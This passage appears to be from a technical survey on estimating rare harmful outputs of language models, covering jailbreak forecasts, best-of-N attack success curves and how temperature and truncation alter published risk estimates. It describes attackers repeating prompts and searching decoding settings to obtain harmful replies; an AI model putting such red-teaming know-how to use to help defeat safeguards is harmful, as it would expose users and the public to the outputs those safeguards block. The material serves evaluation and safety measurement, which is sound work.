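Attackers make the mismatch worse because they change their prompts in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated a shift in the password experiment by drawing test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, and the squared forecast error rose 4.5-fold. They also proved that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

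Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on prompts from actual use. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often behaviors occur on prompts like those in deployment, but it loses resolution for rarer behaviors, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecast while a service runs. The operator could then check each forecast against the next batch of traffic and see any bend in the line before extrapolating to many more prompts. It is unclear whether any developer has published this kind of forecast for a released model.

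### Sending the same prompts many times

A related power law describes what happens when an attacker repeats a fixed set of prompts instead of sending new ones. Earlier studies of mathematics problems and jailbreaks counted a prompt as a success if any of $k$ attempts worked. Averaged over the set, the success rate followed

$$-\ln(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

for positive constants $a$ and $b$. Once most prompts have succeeded, the left side is roughly the share that still has not. With $b = 0.3$, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share in half.

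Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is surprising. A single prompt with elicitation probability $r$ fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-r)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. At $r = 0.1$, the chance of 99 failures in a row is about 3 in 100,000. They confirmed the exponential decline for individual prompts in both studies' data.

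The slower decline of the average comes from prompts with very low elicitation probabilities. Suppose that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of prompts with no success after $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-r)^k\,dr = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The prompts that remain are mostly those with a probability below about $1/k$, and their number shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears if and only if the density of elicitation probabilities near zero is proportional to $r^{b-1}$.

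This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a jailbreak success rate that rose faster than any power law. Every prompt in the set worked within the number of attempts allowed, so no very resistant prompts were left to slow the rise in the average.

The forecast for new prompts and the forecast for repeated attempts therefore depend on opposite ends of the same distribution, so a good fit at one end is no evidence of a good fit at the other. The riskiest prompts determine how the worst-query risk grows with the number of prompts, while the most resistant prompts determine how quickly repeated attempts succeed on the prompts that remain.

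Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this relation to predict the success of attackers who can make many attempts. They assume that the elicitation probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters to the number of successes for each prompt. One of these, $\alpha$, sets how quickly resistance wears down. If a share $A_n$ of prompts has succeeded within $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

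$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts, the forecast is 80% after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text succeeded less often than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt, but more often by the 15th.

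The fitted parameters could change with a different set of prompts or a different attack. The Beta distribution also gives every prompt a probability above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. But if sampling truncates unlikely tokens, some prompts may have no chance of producing the behavior. A hundred attempts will rarely distinguish such a prompt from one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which would also fail every time in 99% of cases. Distinguishing them takes many more attempts, such as 100,000, over which the second prompt would almost certainly produce the behavior at least once.

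## Whether an estimate made at one decoding setting holds at another

The published studies of rare outputs use temperatures of 0 and 1, and a service may use neither. An operator relying on a published estimate therefore needs to know which setting it describes and whether it can be converted to the service's own setting.

### The settings behind the published estimates

| Study | Temperature | Truncation | What varies between draws |
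|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 0 | No effect | Prompt |
| Parulekar and Liu | 0 | No effect | Prompt |
| Jones and colleagues | 1 for aggregate risk, not stated for the repeated-sampling test | None stated | Prompt and output |
| Angell and colleagues | 1, with one greedy reply per request for comparison | None stated | Output |
| Dorman and colleagues | 1 | None | Output |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 1 for the original, altered and blended models | None stated | Output |

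Truncation makes no difference at temperature 0, because top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the most likely token. None of the other four studies reports truncating the tested model's outputs, but only Dorman and colleagues rule it out. They describe their plain draws as ancestral sampling, which draws every token from the model's full distribution. Angell and colleagues report a top-p of 1.0, which removes nothing, but it applies to the model that rewrote the requests.

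The omission matters because generation software can truncate by default. If it truncated Angell and colleagues' 10,000 reference draws, some requests could have a reference value of zero even though their untruncated probability is above zero. This would not show up in the comparison, which left out every request with a reference value of zero.

The different settings also limit comparisons between methods. Pernice and Aranguri say their method outperforms earlier ones, citing Angell and colleagues and Wu and Hilton. But the importance sampling they compared it with reweights replies to a fixed prompt, so it does not test Wu and Hilton's searches for prompts.

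### Running the same method at another temperature

For behavior that consists of a single token, a positive temperature makes part of the problem easier. One run of the model gives the exact probability of the target token $t$ after a prompt $x$. The quantity to estimate is the average of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,p_T(t \mid x)\,\right]$$

Only the average over prompts remains hard to estimate, and the difficulty depends on which prompts contribute most. Suppose that at temperature 1 the target token has a probability of 60% after one prompt in 100 million, where it is the top token, and $10^{-7}$ after every other prompt. Its average probability is $10^{-8}$ under greedy decoding and $1.06 \times 10^{-7}$ at temperature 1. The other prompts contribute nearly all of the temperature-1 average, so even a small random sample of prompts estimates it well.

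Suppose instead that the target's probability after ordinary prompts is $10^{-12}$. The average at temperature 1 falls to $6 \times 10^{-9}$, and almost all of it comes from the rare prompts. A sample of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly contain none of them, so the estimate will be $10^{-12}$, which is 6,000 times too low. Under greedy decoding the same sample would give zero, so the tester would at least know that the search had found nothing.

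Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods can keep the same prompt weights and need only replace the yes-or-no result for each prompt with the target's probability. QLD would have to average that probability over its recombined activations. Its shortcut for handling 4.3 billion combinations relies on a yes-or-no result, so the tester would probably have to average over a random sample of them instead.

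GA-AMLS could treat the randomness of sampling as part of the input. Drawing a token at temperature $T$ is equivalent to adding an independent random number $g_i$ from a standard Gumbel distribution to each $z_i/T$ and choosing the token with the highest sum. The score for multilevel splitting would then be

$$\left(\frac{z_t}{T} + g_t\right) - \max_{j \ne t}\left(\frac{z_j}{T} + g_j\right)$$

and the random walk would change the noise as well as the activation. Parulekar and Liu tested only greedy decoding, so how well this would work is unknown.

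For longer outputs, one run of the model no longer gives the behavior's probability. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates for single prompts with methods like Wu and Hilton's for distributions of prompts. A tester could draw a prompt from one proposal distribution and a reply from another, then give the pair the weight

$$w(x, y) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

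Only $p_T(y \mid x)$ depends on the service's temperature, so the tester can reuse replies from the altered model and recompute their weights for a new temperature. This fails at temperature 0, where the original model can produce only one reply. The altered model is unlikely to draw that reply, so nearly every weight is zero, and it is simpler to run the original model once.

In Dorman and colleagues' random walk, the model would write each new ending at the new temperature, and the acceptance rule would stay the same. If the tested property is the log probability of the text, the tester must also choose whether to measure it at the old temperature or the new one. The tester can reuse existing samples by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of the output's probability at the new temperature to its probability at the old one. This requires the token probabilities, which the walk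 itself often does not need.

Pernice and Aranguri's extrapolation would have to reach further at a lower temperature. Dividing the blended logits by $T$ is the same as blending the two models' divided logits. If compliance depends on a choice between two tokens, its log odds therefore stay linear in $\alpha$, with a slope $1/T$ times as steep. In the earlier example, compliance at a temperature of 1 is 90% in the variant and 0.01% in the original, and it falls to 1% at $\alpha = 0.60$. At a temperature of 0.7, it falls to 1% at $\alpha = 0.47$. With 100 replies at each value of $\alpha$, compliance therefore becomes too rare to measure at a smaller $\alpha$, and the fitted line has to be extended further to reach the original model.

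### Reweighting from one temperature to another

Temperature can itself provide a proposal distribution. A tester who wants a probability at temperature 1 can draw outputs at a higher temperature, where unlikely tokens are more common, and reweight them. Write $p_t$ for the probability at temperature 1 of the token drawn at position $t$, and $S_t(T)$ for the sum over the vocabulary of all the probabilities raised to the power $1/T$. The weight of an output drawn at temperature $T$ is

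$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p_t}{p_t^{1/T}/S_t(T)} = \prod_t S_t(T)\,p_t^{\,1-1/T}$$

The same logits give both probabilities, so the tester needs no second model.

Suppose that the behavior depends on one token with a probability of $10^{-4}$, and a single alternative has nearly all the rest. At a temperature of 1.5, the rare token appears about 21 times as often. But the higher temperature also changes all the other tokens, and each of them adds variation to the weight. If each is a choice between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight for that position is

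$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.567} + \frac{0.4^2}{0.433} \approx 1.0044$$

where 0.567 and 0.433 are the two probabilities at 1.5. This number multiplies itself at every position. The table assumes that these choices do not affect the behavior. Naive sampling at temperature 1 would need a million draws for the same 10% standard error.

| Other tokens drawn at $T = 1.5$ | Increase in variance | Draws needed for 10% error |
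|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 times | 52,000 |
| 200 | 2.4 times | 110,000 |
| 700 | 21 times | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 80 times | 3.7 million |

Beyond about 700 tokens, the higher temperature hurts the estimate more than it helps. If the rare token comes early, the tester can avoid most of this harm by returning to temperature 1 after the first 25 tokens, much as Angell and colleagues switch from the altered model back to the original.

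The method often works less well with a real vocabulary than with a choice between two tokens, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 90% and 1,000 others have 0.01% each. At a temperature of 1.5, the top token's probability falls to 30%, but each rare token becomes only seven times as likely because all the other rare tokens gain too. One such position multiplies the variance by 2.7, and ten multiply it by about 20,000. Most of the resulting text would also be garbled, so few draws would show any coherent behavior.

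Reweighting works better from a high temperature to a low one than the other way round. Suppose a tester has outputs drawn at temperature 1 and wants a rare token's probability at 0.7. That probability is $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, so naive sampling at 0.7 would need 52 million draws for a 10% error. If the rest of the text contains 200 two-way choices, reweighting the draws from temperature 1 takes about 4 million. Estimating the probability at temperature 1 by reweighting draws from 0.7 takes at least 52 million, while naive sampling at temperature 1 takes a million.

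Extrapolation over temperature is also risky. A tester could measure a behavior at two high temperatures, where it is common, plot the logarithm of its probability against $1/T$, and extend a straight line to a lower temperature. For a single unlikely token, this plot is nearly linear, but a behavior that can arise in several ways may not follow the line. The behavior in the earlier example has two routes, one through a token with a probability of $10^{-4}$ and one through ten tokens with probabilities of 0.4 each. A line through its exact rates at temperatures of 2 and 1.5 gives a probability that is about 40% too low at temperature 1 and about 370 times too low at 0.5. This happens because the first route supplies most of the hits at the high temperatures, while the second supplies almost all of them at 0.5.

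### Why truncation allows conversion in only one direction

Outputs drawn without truncation can represent a truncated setting. The tester gives a weight of zero to every output that contains a token the rule would remove. Every other output gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\prod_t m_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that the rule keeps at position $t$. The conversion is exact on average but can waste most of the draws. If the rule keeps 97% of the probability at each position, only 4.8% of 100-token outputs survive, and only about five in a million 400-token outputs do. For long outputs, drawing new ones with the truncation rule switched on will usually take less work.

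Converting an estimate made with truncation to one without it leaves out everything that truncation removed. Suppose that a behavior has a probability of $10^{-4}$ without truncation, and that $3 \times 10^{-5}$ of this comes from 100-token outputs that survive the rule above. Truncation makes those outputs 21 times as likely, so the behavior's probability becomes $6.3 \times 10^{-4}$. A tester who samples with truncation and multiplies each hit by $\prod_t m_t$ will recover the $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The other $7 \times 10^{-5}$ comes from outputs that truncation removes, so drawing more samples won't reveal it.

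The result is therefore a lower limit on the untruncated probability. The tester can also calculate the total probability of the removed outputs, which is 1 minus the average of $\prod_t m_t$ over the truncated draws. Adding this to the lower limit gives an upper limit. In the example, the removed outputs have a total probability of 95.2%, so the upper limit is useless.

An estimate of zero under top-p does not show that the behavior will be rare when a user turns top-p off. In the earlier example of a single token with a probability of $10^{-4}$, top-p at 0.9 makes the behavior impossible, but with top-p off and a temperature of 1, a million requests would produce about 100 occurrences. Greedy decoding is the most extreme form of truncation, equivalent to top-k with $k = 1$.

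### What a different setting does to a forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast deployment risk from a line fitted to the scores $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$ of the riskiest test prompts. As an illustration, suppose that changing the temperature simply divided the logarithm of every elicitation probability by $T$. Then

$$-\ln r_T = \frac{-\ln r}{T}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \psi_T = \psi + \ln T$$

Every score would shift by the same amount, so the line would keep its slope $a$ and its intercept would change from $b$ to $b - a \ln T$. In the earlier worked example, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would fall from $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ at temperature 1 to $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at temperature 0.7. The deployment would need about 17 times as many prompts for its riskiest one to reach the original $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

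Real elicitation probabilities do not follow this rule. For one fixed text at a temperature below 1, rescaling makes the probability higher than the rule predicts, especially if the text contains many uncertain choices. For a behavior that covers many texts, the probability can be lower than predicted. Suppose 100 different tokens each have a probability of $10^{-6}$ and any of them produces the behavior, while the top token has nearly all the remaining probability. The behavior's probability is then $10^{-4}$ at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, the rule predicts $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$, but the true probability is $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

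If prompts differ in these respects, the slope changes too, and a lower temperature can even raise the forecast. For example, suppose the prompt at the top 1% has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ that depends on one token, and the prompt at the top 0.1% has an elicitation probability of about $10^{-6}$ that depends on 15 tokens, each with probability 0.4.

| Prompt | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
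| Top 1% | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Top 0.1% | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Line's forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Both measured probabilities fall, but the first falls much further, so the line climbs more steeply with the number of prompts and the forecast rises tenfold. If the still riskier prompts resemble the second prompt, their probabilities also fall at 0.7, and the higher forecast is wrong. The order of the prompts can also change, so the ten riskiest may differ between temperatures.

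Truncation can leave too few points to fit a line, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of zero has a score of minus infinity and can't be included. In their repeated-sampling test, Jones and colleagues increased the number of replies per prompt from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten prompts had produced the behavior. Sampling more replies helps if the probabilities are small, but not if truncation has reduced them to zero.

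A developer should therefore recompute the elicitation probabilities at the decoding setting the service uses and fit the line again. Most of the misuse tests use fixed sentences, so the developer needs only the logits from one run of the model over each prompt and sentence. If a judge has to identify the behavior in complete replies, the developer needs either new samples or old ones reweighted for the new setting.

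One of Jones and colleagues' measures gives the same result at every temperature. In their two-option questions, they count a system prompt as causing a misaligned choice if the misaligned answer's probability exceeds 50%. Changing the temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely, so the same system prompts pass this threshold at every positive temperature, and the same ones produce the misaligned answer under greedy decoding. The probability of sampling the misaligned answer still changes with temperature. If it is 10% at temperature 1, it is 4.2% at 0.7 and zero under greedy decoding.

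### When users choose the setting

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose its temperature and truncation rule, and some hosted services also allow this. Angell and colleagues generated their rewritten requests through xAI's API, setting the temperature to 1.0, top-p to 1.0 and the length limit to 10,000 tokens. An estimate made at a service's default settings does not cover customers who change them.

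According to Angell and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that people could get harmful replies from models simply by searching over decoding settings. Someone who does this can get the highest elicitation probability among the available settings, rather than the one at the default. The highest temperature is not always the riskiest, since a memorized passage can be more likely at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

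For ordinary use, the operator can treat the setting as part of the request. If a share $\pi_s$ of requests uses setting $s$, and the behavior's average probability among those requests is $\bar r_s$, the overall probability is

$$\bar r = \sum_s \pi_s\,\bar r_s$$

Suppose 99% of requests use top-p at 0.9, which makes a behavior impossible, and the other 1% turn top-p off and produce the behavior with probability $10^{-4}$. The overall probability is $10^{-6}$. A service with 3 billion requests a day would then see about 3,000 occurrences, all from the 1%. If those requests also raised the temperature to 1.5, and the behavior depended on a single unlikely token, the daily number would rise to about 65,000.

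### What a reported estimate has to include

A usable report gives the exact model, the prompt or the source of the prompts, the temperature, and the truncation rule with its threshold. If the program applies both temperature and truncation, the report also has to give their order. It should also state when there was no truncation and describe any other adjustment to the logits, such as a penalty for repeating words.

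The length limit matters because a test that stops after 100 tokens, like the one Dorman and colleagues used, misses behavior that first appears at token 300. The report should also say whether users can change the setting and, if so, which values the estimate covers.

The judge's instructions are especially important when comparing temperatures because they can affect the measured effect of temperature. Angell and colleagues' judge for harmful requests gives its lowest grade to replies with no coherent, useful information. Pernice and Aranguri had GPT-5.4-mini apply a rubric for detecting refusals. At a high temperature, a garbled reply that never refuses could count as compliance under a refusal rubric but as harmless under the first judge's instructions.

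The counts behind an estimate let readers work out its uncertainty. For naive sampling, it might be enough to report that 12 of 100,000 replies to a given prompt showed the behavior, at temperature 0.7 followed by top-p 0.95, with a limit of 500 tokens. These counts give a 95% interval of $6.2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, which doesn't account for the judge's errors. For importance sampling, the report also needs the proposal's decoding setting and the weights of the hits.

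A tester who saves the output text can convert an estimate to a new setting later by recomputing every token's probability with the same model. If the model may become unavailable, the tester should also save the sums $S_t(T)$ for several temperatures at each position, because the sampled token's own probability is not enough for the conversion. This means storing one number per temperature at each position, rather than the tens of thousands in a full set of logits. Converting to a different truncation rule requires more data, including each sampled token's rank and the total probability of the tokens that the new rule would keep.
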